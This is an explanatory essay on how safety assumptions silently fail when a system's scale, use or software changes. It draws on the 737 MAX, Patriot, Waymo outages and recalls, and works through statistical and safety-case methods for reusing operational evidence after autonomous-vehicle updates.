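In the 737 MAX, safety came to depend more on the pilots because the hazard grew, not because anyone removed a safeguard. The entry in the hazard analysis could keep its wording and rating even though the event it described had become four times as large. This makes the 737 MAX the clearest of the four examples of a statement that stopped matching the system without being edited.

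Ariane 5 is the simplest case by this measure, and it resembles Jackson's lift with a new brake. The software met the same specification on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, but the physical conditions around it changed, so the assumption no longer held.

### What looks obvious afterwards

Each of these assumptions looks foolish on its own in an accident report, but the engineers encountered it among thousands of others, most of which held.

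Engineers had examined the number conversions in the software reused on Ariane 5 and protected several of them, and Ariane 4's flights had since appeared to support their judgement about the rest. The common account of the failure, that somebody carelessly forgot to check whether a number fitted, is therefore too harsh. Leaving proven software alone was also reasonable, and a reviewer who proposed rewriting it for the new rocket would have had to explain why the rewrite was safer. But someone should have been suspicious because the software had been proven on another rocket's trajectory.

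The assumption about pilots is harder to judge. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the KNKT said the assumption was consistent with industry guidelines, although it turned out to be incorrect. A reviewer in 2016 would have found that Boeing's reasoning matched accepted practice. It took two crashes (a second MAX went down in Ethiopia in March 2019) to establish that the practice required too much of crews. The change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees can't be excused in the same way, because anyone who compared the old safety assessment with the new design could have seen the discrepancy at the time.

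That difference separates the four cases fairly well. Comparing documents would have been enough to question the MCAS limit, and a list of the parts removed from the MK27, with everything that used each part, would have revealed the squat switches. For Ariane 5, the comparison needed a number missing from the specification. In Tesla's case, a reviewer had nothing to compare, because no limit, part or trajectory had changed on paper. The fault could appear only in a car that had been asleep, and before that weekend, waking from Sentry Mode was one of many ordinary things a parked Tesla did.

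## What happens when only the operation changes?

An operational change can make a safety assumption false even when the code and hardware stay the same. An engineer who checks the list of software releases for risky changes won't find it. Tesla's problem with waking from Sentry Mode, by contrast, appeared only after a firmware update.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from the company's remote staff and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

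According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions in already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stops in the regulator's category for cars that stand for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

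The delays affected the emergency services too. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the city's emergency management director as saying her dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

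Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them to match its current scale. The requests had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, whose work on braking distances came up earlier, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Each car took the cautious action its designers intended, but that action relied on somebody answering soon.

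The design is still partly to blame, because it left a car standing at a junction when nobody answered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the standard definitions of automated driving need a minimum requirement for the "minimal risk condition", the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Before the outage, he wrote that he didn't know what a Waymo car does while it waits for help. He thinks the answer affects whether the system qualifies as level 4, the level at which a vehicle must be able to reach safety without a human.

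### How a backlog builds up

Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff have to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The request rates in this example are invented. Suppose 20 remote staff look after 800 cars, and each can handle two requests a minute, so they can handle 40 a minute in total. The staffing ratio is fairly realistic, since Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026).

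| Situation | Requests per minute | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: all 800 cars ask once an hour | 13 | None |
| Small outage: 100 cars ask every ten minutes and 700 once an hour | 22 | None |
| Large outage: all 800 cars ask every ten minutes | 80 | Grows by 40 a minute at first |

On an ordinary day, the staff are busy only a third of the time. If the cars' requests are independent, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute about once in 2,000 years. But they aren't independent in a power cut, which confuses all the cars at once. A manager who overlooks this might reasonably conclude from the figures that the company has too many staff. Small outages won't reveal the mistake, because the staff can handle those.

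The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. With W cars waiting, the backlog changes each minute by

(800 − W)/10 − 40

which reaches zero when W is 400. Half the fleet is then standing still, and each new request takes ten minutes to answer. The backlog gets halfway to that level in about seven minutes, so in this example a company that took 55 minutes to suspend its service would have acted far too late.

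Keeping up with 80 requests a minute would mean doubling the staff for a rare event. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company analyses demand and can increase remote assistance to match. That helps if the extra people can start within minutes.

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car in the example sent a request every 30 minutes during the outage, there would be 27 requests a minute, which the original 20 people could handle. Waymo can now reduce requests in a similar way by marking a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. But the confirmations were a safeguard, and the cars now make more decisions at dark junctions without them. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence about how well the cars make those decisions,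 but Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings a remote worker had confirmed.

A larger fleet can be worse off even if the company hires staff in proportion. A fleet a tenth the size, with two people looking after 80 cars, would have the same ten-minute wait. But 40 stationary cars are a nuisance, whereas 400 can block junctions across a city and hold up ambulances. Growth can also lead a company to employ fewer people per car. If requests are independent, their random ups and downs matter less in a large fleet, so it needs fewer people per car to answer equally fast on an ordinary day. Waymo's figures for February 2026 don't show whether its staffing per car has fallen.

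Waymo said the surge in requests also caused delays on its emergency hotline. Firefighters would normally call that hotline about a stalled car in their way, so this fallback became slower when the city most needed it.

### Floods and freeway construction

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars had problems on two kinds of road that are harder to drive on than an ordinary city street. Waymo's filing on the first problem, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept driving. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone.

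Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This remedy was interim, and NHTSA (2026) noted in its reply that the final one was still under development. Narrowing the ODD was sensible because Waymo could do it within hours, but it relies on forecasts and maps to identify the dangerous roads, since the car's own response to deep water had failed.

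Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank and doesn't connect the fault to its expansion, though one can infer a connection. Slowing down is a good response to a puddle and may have been enough on the roads where the service began, but each new city brings its own weather and drainage, and Electrek (2026) lists six cities where the recalled fleet operated. However, the weakness may have been there from the start, since Phoenix, one of the company's oldest markets, also has flash floods, and the recall covers equipment produced since March 2022.

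More driving could have exposed such a weakness even without a new city. Waymo's fleet covered about two million miles a week in autumn 2025 and over four million by February 2026. If its cars meet a dangerously flooded road once every 50 million miles, doubling the weekly mileage from two million to four million cuts the average time between encounters from 25 weeks to about 12. The risk per mile is the same, but it is much less safe to rely on an unwritten assumption that the software will be improved before a car meets deep water.

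The other recall covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June.

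This filing does tie the fault to a type of road, because it covers only vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo describes the fault as failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. (A wrong order of priorities also caused the school bus recall.) The updated software changes the order of priorities, recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

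Waymo may have taken the faulty priorities from city driving, though it doesn't say so. This is plausible because a car that swerves into a coned-off lane at 25 mph has much more time to correct itself than one at 65 mph. With the response time and brakes from the ladder example, the stopping distance rises from 43 m at 20 m/s to 85 m at 29 m/s (about 65 mph). The timing also fits. According to a reposted press article, *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, the company started offering freeway rides in late 2025, only months before the first of these events. But its engineers may equally have written the priorities for freeways and got them wrong, in which case the assumption never drifted.

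Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Waymo doesn't say how many of the cars met the same closure, but identical software in the same place will tend to make the same mistake. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly. A company that estimates its risk as a rate per million miles, treating events as independent, could be as unprepared for seven in one day as the manager in the queue example was for the outage.

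Waymo's remedy for the construction zones also lets remote staff do more when a car has entered one. This is probably an improvement, but it gives those staff another job when several cars may need them at once.

### Taking the driver out

Many driverless cars start as ordinary cars, whose manufacturers assessed the brakes, steering and lights on the assumption that a person would be driving. That assessment normally follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure), and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm (controllability). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and hazards rated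 below A need only ordinary quality management.

For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, controllability decides the level:

| Controllability class | How many drivers could usually avoid the harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

Suppose a fault cuts the power assistance to the brakes. A driver can still stop by pressing the pedal much harder, so the manufacturer might rate the failure C1 and develop the part to level B. If a company then replaces the driver with software that can't brake harder to compensate, nobody can control the failure. The rating becomes C3 and the required level becomes D. The part is the same and fails as often as before, but its developers worked to level B, two levels below the one now required.

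*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes this problem and lists things that manufacturers have counted on drivers to do: keep control after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes manually when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road, steer to a stop by starlight when the headlights fail, and find a way to the roadside after debris has smashed the windscreen. Few people would think to include the last two in a specification for driving software.

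The team that adds the driving software may be unable to look up these assumptions because the carmaker owns the analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining the assumptions or reconstructing them. If neither is possible, they recommend that the team analyse how each vehicle component could fail and also treat defects reported in comparable production cars as failures that could happen again. Such defects include unintended acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. The team needs both methods because its own analysis covers only the failures it can imagine, and defect reports cover only those that have already happened.

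Koopman and Widen (2024) argue more broadly in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry safety standards carries assumptions from human-supervised driving. Changing one rating in a table won't remove those assumptions. Severity and exposure can also change, since a robotaxi is used differently from a family car.

Removing the driver doesn't necessarily make a hazard harder to control. Software can react faster than a person and doesn't panic when a tyre bursts, and engineers can repeat the same tyre-burst test a thousand times. A company that can show this may be entitled to a better rating than the original. But it has to do so for each failure, whereas the carmaker could assume a competent driver for all of them.

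Remote staff can't take over this role for sudden failures. Even if an agent understood the problem and replied within two seconds, a car at 20 m/s would have travelled 40 m. During the San Francisco outage, some cars waited minutes for a reply. Boeing expected too much of the 737 MAX's pilots, but they were in the cockpit, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the controls.

### The Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

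The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed because it ran for longer than its designers had intended. They had designed it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, staying in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army kept Patriot batteries in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, published its investigation as *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

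After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be next and processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. If the prediction was too far off, the system lost the missile. The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from startup, and the software multiplied this whole number to convert it to seconds, using registers of only 24 bits.

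A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The figures in GAO's report correspond to a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds at each tick, which is what remains after cutting off the binary value of a tenth at 23 places. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift:

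| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system couldn't track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times that limit.

The Scud's speed made the problem worse, because the shift is proportional to the target's speed as well as to running time. Scuds flew at about 3,750 mph, while the aircraft the Patriot was meant for flew at up to about 1,500 mph. Against an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph, the clock error would have taken about 50 hours to produce a shift of 137 m. Long running times would therefore eventually have caused trouble against aircraft too, but they did so much sooner against Scuds.

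The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so it isn't a perfect example of unchanged software. Each installation required shutting the system down for at least an hour or two, which would also have reset the clock. Frequent updates may therefore have hidden the error for a while.

The Army was warned two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when the Patriot Project Office received data that Israeli commanders had recorded from their Patriots. American commanders had decided against external recorders because they feared these would shut the system down. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual, because they assumed that other users didn't run the system for that long. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but the Army had to deliver it to every battery in a war zone, and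 it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. It didn't say how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose targets. They could have calculated a limit of 20 hours from the Israeli data, since a shift of 20% every eight hours reaches 50% in that time. A crew could have stayed well below that limit by restarting the system every few hours, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds.

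## How much of the old safety evidence still counts after a change?

A record of safe operation is evidence about the version, place and pattern of use that produced it. A thousand trouble-free eight-hour runs of a Patriot battery would have been good evidence about the next eight-hour run, but no evidence about the hundredth hour of a longer one. Similarly, if version 1 of a robotaxi's software drives 50 million miles without killing anyone and the company then installs version 2, those miles support a claim about version 2 only if the two versions are similar in the ways that affect safety. A company that quotes its total mileage is relying on that safety assumption, even if nobody has written it down.

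### Counting clean miles

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the car has to drive until a car with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

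American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the miles required.

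Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. At the four million miles a week it had reached by February 2026, Waymo's fleet would need about 69 weeks, but only if its software stayed the same throughout. If the company instead released a new version every six weeks and restarted the count each time, each version would drive 24 million miles. Driving that distance with no deaths would show only that the rate is below 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human figure. With the same fleet size and release schedule, further years of driving would not let the company claim a lower rate.

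Restarting the mileage count after a change weakens claims about common events less than claims about rare ones. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is at least as safe would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about a week of Waymo's driving. But a large fleet will have some injury crashes, so this calculation, which assumes none, soon stops applying. Showing that a fleet's injury rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes 161 million miles, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

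If the company doesn't restart the count, it assumes that the newest release is no more dangerous than the ones that did most of the driving. The total can't be used to test this assumption, because a release ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have about an 80% chance of driving its first two million miles without a death. The death-free total would then be two million miles larger.

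IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They have some sympathy with the complaint that this is too strict, because small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do. The old evidence is therefore still relevant after a small change, but less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

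### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics offers a way to do this. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely they think each possible fatality rate is, and updates it as the miles accumulate. When events are rare, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can defend a complete prior. But a safety engineer might be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver", perhaps because a simple, separately verified subsystem can always bring the car to a stop.

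Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part that the engineer can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars in roughly these steps:

1. State the partial belief. With probability θ, the fatality rate is at most ε. Here θ is 0.9 and ε is a hundredth of the human rate.
2. Consider every prior distribution that fits this statement. There are infinitely many.
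3. Find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after n clean miles. It puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, the limit in the claim, because clean miles are worst at exposing a car that is only slightly too dangerous.
4. Update that distribution.

The result is

confidence = θ·e^(−εn) / [θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn)]

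and every other distribution that fits the belief gives at least as much. Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

To support a claim that an autonomous vehicle is as safe as human drivers, the method requires 69 million fatality-free miles when θ is 0.9 and 476 million when θ is 0.1. These are about a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles and about 1.7 times that figure, respectively.

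The 69 million figure is less of an improvement than it appears, because confidence was already 90% before the driving began and the driving raised it by five points. RAND's 95% also describes how often the test would catch a car at the limit, whereas the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief that this car is below it. Most of the work is in justifying the initial 90%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

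A death also greatly increases the mileage needed. With θ at 0.9 and one death on the record, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, more than three times what an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a flat prior requires. A prior is also conservative only with respect to a particular question. The least favourable prior for confidence in a limit differs from the least favourable prior for the expected fatality rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

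### "No worse than" the old version

After an update, the old version A and the new version B each have an unknown fatality rate. Engineers who release B normally believe, with confidence φ that falls short of certainty, that it is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues take a version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim above, and calculate how far B must drive without a death before the same claim holds for B.

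| Doubt about "B is no worse than A" (1 − φ) | Clean miles that B must drive |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | About 19 million |
| 20% | About 170 million |

If there is no doubt, A's miles count in full. One percent doubt requires another 19 million miles of driving, which would take Waymo nearly five weeks at its 2026 rate.

The last row is correct, even though B now needs far more miles than A did when starting from zero. The 90% belief in hundredfold safety was about A, and it supports B only through the comparison between them. The least favourable distribution puts all the doubt on one possibility, that A is almost perfect and B is slightly too dangerous. Clean miles by A make that possibility more likely relative to the alternatives in which A is less safe. With 20% doubt and no miles from B, the formula gives 77% confidence in B after 500 million clean miles by A, but only 54% after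 ten billion.

A better record for the old car, A, can make the new car, B, more suspect, a conclusion few engineers would accept. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, attribute this to the wording of the assumption that "B is probably no worse than A". That assumption can hold simply because B comes from a good factory and A from a less good one, in which case learning that A is exceptionally good makes B less likely to match it. They propose a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement, that B is no worse than A with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. Failure-free miles by A then never reduce confidence in B, but until B has driven some miles of its own, they cannot raise the guaranteed confidence in B above φ.

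The stronger statement needs more justification. Adding an independent monitor that can stop the car is good justification, because every failure of the new version should also have been a failure of the old. (Amazon made the opposite change when it removed the squat switches.) Retraining a model usually isn't enough, because the new model tends to fix some failures and introduce others.

Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often supposed fixes have made systems less reliable in similar circumstances. By the zero-failure formula, a company would need about 300 releases in a row without a regression to be 95% confident that fewer than one release in a hundred is a regression. At one release every six weeks, that would take nearly 35 years. The company would also have to know that none of the 300 had raised the fatality rate, and the mileage per release is far too small to establish that.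 A φ of 0.99 therefore has to come mostly from analysing the particular change.

### From winter to summer

A new season changes the driving conditions even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will keep driving there through spring and summer. The paper counts scenarios (short driving situations) instead of miles, and treats each season as a distribution over scenarios, because the same scenarios may occur in different proportions. In its example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% of summer scenarios, and the paper uses this difference to support a 90% belief that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence, separately for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The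 claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a guaranteed confidence of 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost no confidence.

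These figures need some caution. The paper leaves out the proof, and its printed conditions don't seem to guarantee confidence that high. The following prior meets all of them:

| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same | 0.1 |
| Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

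Updating it gives 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the value from any permitted prior, so either the calculation used an extra condition or the reported figures are too high.

The paper keeps φ at 0.9 throughout. Shifting the probabilities in the table to match other levels of doubt gives a ceiling on what the method could guarantee:

| Doubt that summer is no worse | 200 clean summer scenarios | The same, plus 1,000 clean winter scenarios |
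|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 76.5% |

So the value of the winter record depends almost entirely on the doubt. The record is worth nearly ten points with no doubt and about two at 10% doubt. At 20%, using it leaves the assessor worse off than ignoring it. Part of that loss comes from the second row of the prior, a car that fails in every winter scenario and is fine in summer. The first winter success rules out this car, which removes some of the support for believing in summer safety. Nobody would seriously believe in such a car, but the stated conditions permit it, and an assessor would do well to add a condition that excludes it.

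Checking whether 90% is the right level of confidence is harder. The drop in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% only shows that summer is safer if those scenarios are about as dangerous in summer as in winter. Suppose the car fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then about 1.5 in 10,000 in winter and 1.0 in 10,000 in summer. If low sun and crowds of cyclists double the failure rate in adverse summer scenarios, the overall summer rate rises to about 1.9 in 10,000 and the assumption is false, even though the 14% and 9% figures are still correct.

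The example does not cover software updates or retraining, and the paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work. Those changes are harder to assess because nobody records the effects of retraining on a network the way a weather service records rainy days.

### Does a small change need only a small check?

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) starts from the safety case instead of the mileage. An earlier project at the University of York, where the team works, produced AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The stages run from defining the component's role, through its requirements, data and training, to verification and deployment. Current practice would be to repeat all six whenever the model is retrained. Picardi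 and colleagues want the effort to be in proportion to the size of the change, an idea they call transfer assurance.

In their proposal, developers first build the full safety case and set up monitors for conditions that would invalidate it. When a monitor detects such a condition, or when a developer wants a better model, people who understand the case judge which parts of it the change affects. Sometimes tightening the limits on where the system may operate is enough. If the model needs retraining, the developers freeze most of the network and train only some layers (transfer learning), then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. For instance, a detector that must learn a new subclass of object may need a small set of new images and some relabelling. The team would have to justify the new labels but could leave the assurance of the historic data unchanged.

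That last saving seems sound, because retraining doesn't make old labels less accurate. The saving on frozen layers seems less certain. Picardi and colleagues suggest that these layers may need no new assurance, but they warn that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. They say they don't yet have a strategy for partial assurance of incrementally trained models.

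The proposal needs a measure of how large a change is, and the number of changed weights is a poor one. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 changes the weights enormously without affecting the network's behaviour. Small changes can also do a lot of damage. In the ContinualDrive benchmark, one planner lost 28 of its 48 passes when only small adapters were trained, twice as many as when every parameter was retrained.

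A small change in every output is more reassuring, but it isn't enough either, because the car acts on thresholds. Suppose the earlier planner, with its threshold of 0.7, encounters a pedestrian in dark clothes who scores between 0.70 and 0.71 from 60 m to 30 m away, and higher only at closer range. If retraining lowers every score by 0.02, the planner receives the detection at less than 30 m instead of 60 m, which is too late for the car in the ladder example because it needed 43 m to stop.

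A team can reasonably use the size of a change to decide how much of the work on data and requirements to repeat, but size is a bad guide to how much of the finished model's behaviour to retest. Rerunning those tests often takes less effort than repeating the other work, because it relies more on computers than on people.

Engineers can limit the effect of some changes in advance by restricting when a new model runs. Suppose the new model runs only when a separate check detects snow, and the old model handles everything else. The old evidence about dry roads still counts, as long as the check doesn't mistake a dry road for a snowy one and both models still meet their deadlines on the same computer.

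### Pooling the miles of many versions

The safety figures companies publish usually cover a fleet over a long period. Waymo's claim to have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, for example, is based on a fleet total, not on results for the software release now on the road.

There are good reasons to pool data across releases. Serious crashes are so rare that no single release drives far enough to have a meaningful rate, so without pooling there is often no figure at all. If releases generally improve, the pooled figure also understates how safe the current one is. A growing fleet weights the pool towards recent software, since a fleet whose total mileage doubles every year has driven half its miles in the past twelve months. Zhao and colleagues also argue that an unchanged safety subsystem may keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts around it change.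 This works if the subsystem catches most of the learned parts' errors, though they note that each update also changes which failures it has to catch.

However, pooling data across versions can hide a bad release. Suppose earlier versions drove 100 million miles with one injury crash per million miles, and a new version with three per million then drives four million miles. The pooled rate rises from 1.00 to 1.08, an 8% change that most readers would put down to chance, even though the injury risk to anyone near one of the company's cars has tripled. The school bus fault wouldn't have shown up in this rate because nobody was hurt.

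A long trend of improvement doesn't show that the latest release is safe. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a test driver or the car itself ended autonomous driving. They consider such models useful for planning road tests but reject them as evidence of safety. A downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the prediction that matters is for the latest release, on which the model has no data yet. If that release is much worse, the forecast won't change until a failure occurs sooner than predicted.

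Pooling is therefore defensible for describing what a company's cars have done so far. Anyone using the pooled data as evidence about the current release also has to assume that this release is no worse than the earlier ones, and say how confident they are in that assumption. Publishing the mileage of each release next to the total would let outsiders work out for themselves how well the data supports the current release. Common events, such as minor collisions, can be compared release by release, so an operator can look directly for a sudden rise in them.

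This is possible only if the records keep the versions apart. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a log that records the software version and driving conditions for each decision by a safety monitor. They analyse what happens when a different detail is missing, whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that data without it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data conservatively. A missing version number could easily have the same effect. For example, four failures in 50,000 decisions is a rate of 8 in 100,000. If the newest release made only 5,000 of those decisions but had all four failures, its own rate is 80 in 100,000, which a log without version numbers would not show.

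## How can assumptions be recorded so that a change leads back to them?

To know before a release which safety claims it will affect, engineers need a record that links each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. A safety case can serve as this record if it states these links explicitly. Engineers in many industries draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation with a public standard.

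### A safety argument as a diagram

GSN uses a different shape for each kind of statement. The examples use the vehicle that has to stop for a ladder, with its original brakes, computer and detector.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The vehicle stops before any stationary obstacle in its lane |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a claim breaks down into smaller ones | Compare the distance needed with the detection range |
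| Solution | Circle | A piece of evidence | Report of braking tests on the current tyres |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope of a claim | Dry, level roads at up to 20 m/s |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument takes as true | The brakes take effect within 0.5 s |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | A stationary obstacle needs the longest stopping distance |

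Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. Large safety cases consist of modules, and a claim in one module can point to a goal that another team supports in its own module. For example, the vehicle's argument might cite the goal "detects obstacles at 60 m" from the perception team's module.

An assumption appears in the diagram as an oval with no evidence beneath it, so it is easy to record one that nobody has checked. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to validate their assumptions and document them in the safety case. For example, if a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and its developers calculate that distance from assumed braking performance and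 road friction, they must validate and document those values. SACE also uses a black square to mark elements that need a further argument for why they should be trusted. A list of hazards needs such an argument, for instance, because the whole case depends on the list being complete.

### Following the arrows after a change

Change impact analysis traces which claims, assumptions and tests a proposed change affects. On a GSN diagram, it goes roughly like this:

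1. Find every element that depends on the thing being changed. For new tyres, these include the report of the braking tests.
2. Follow the arrows backwards from each of these elements to the claims that rely on it. An assumption or context attached to a claim also applies to everything below that claim, so the search has to go down as well as up.
3. Decide whether each claim is still valid, now invalid or uncertain.
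4. Replace the evidence for the claims that are invalid or uncertain, and continue upwards from any that have changed.

If the new tyres reduce braking from 6 to 5 m/s² and nothing else changes, the old test report no longer describes this vehicle. The claim that it brakes at 6 m/s² is invalid, which makes the claim about stopping for obstacles uncertain. The recalculated stopping distance is 50 m, within the 60 m detection range, so the claim about stopping is valid again and the search can stop there.

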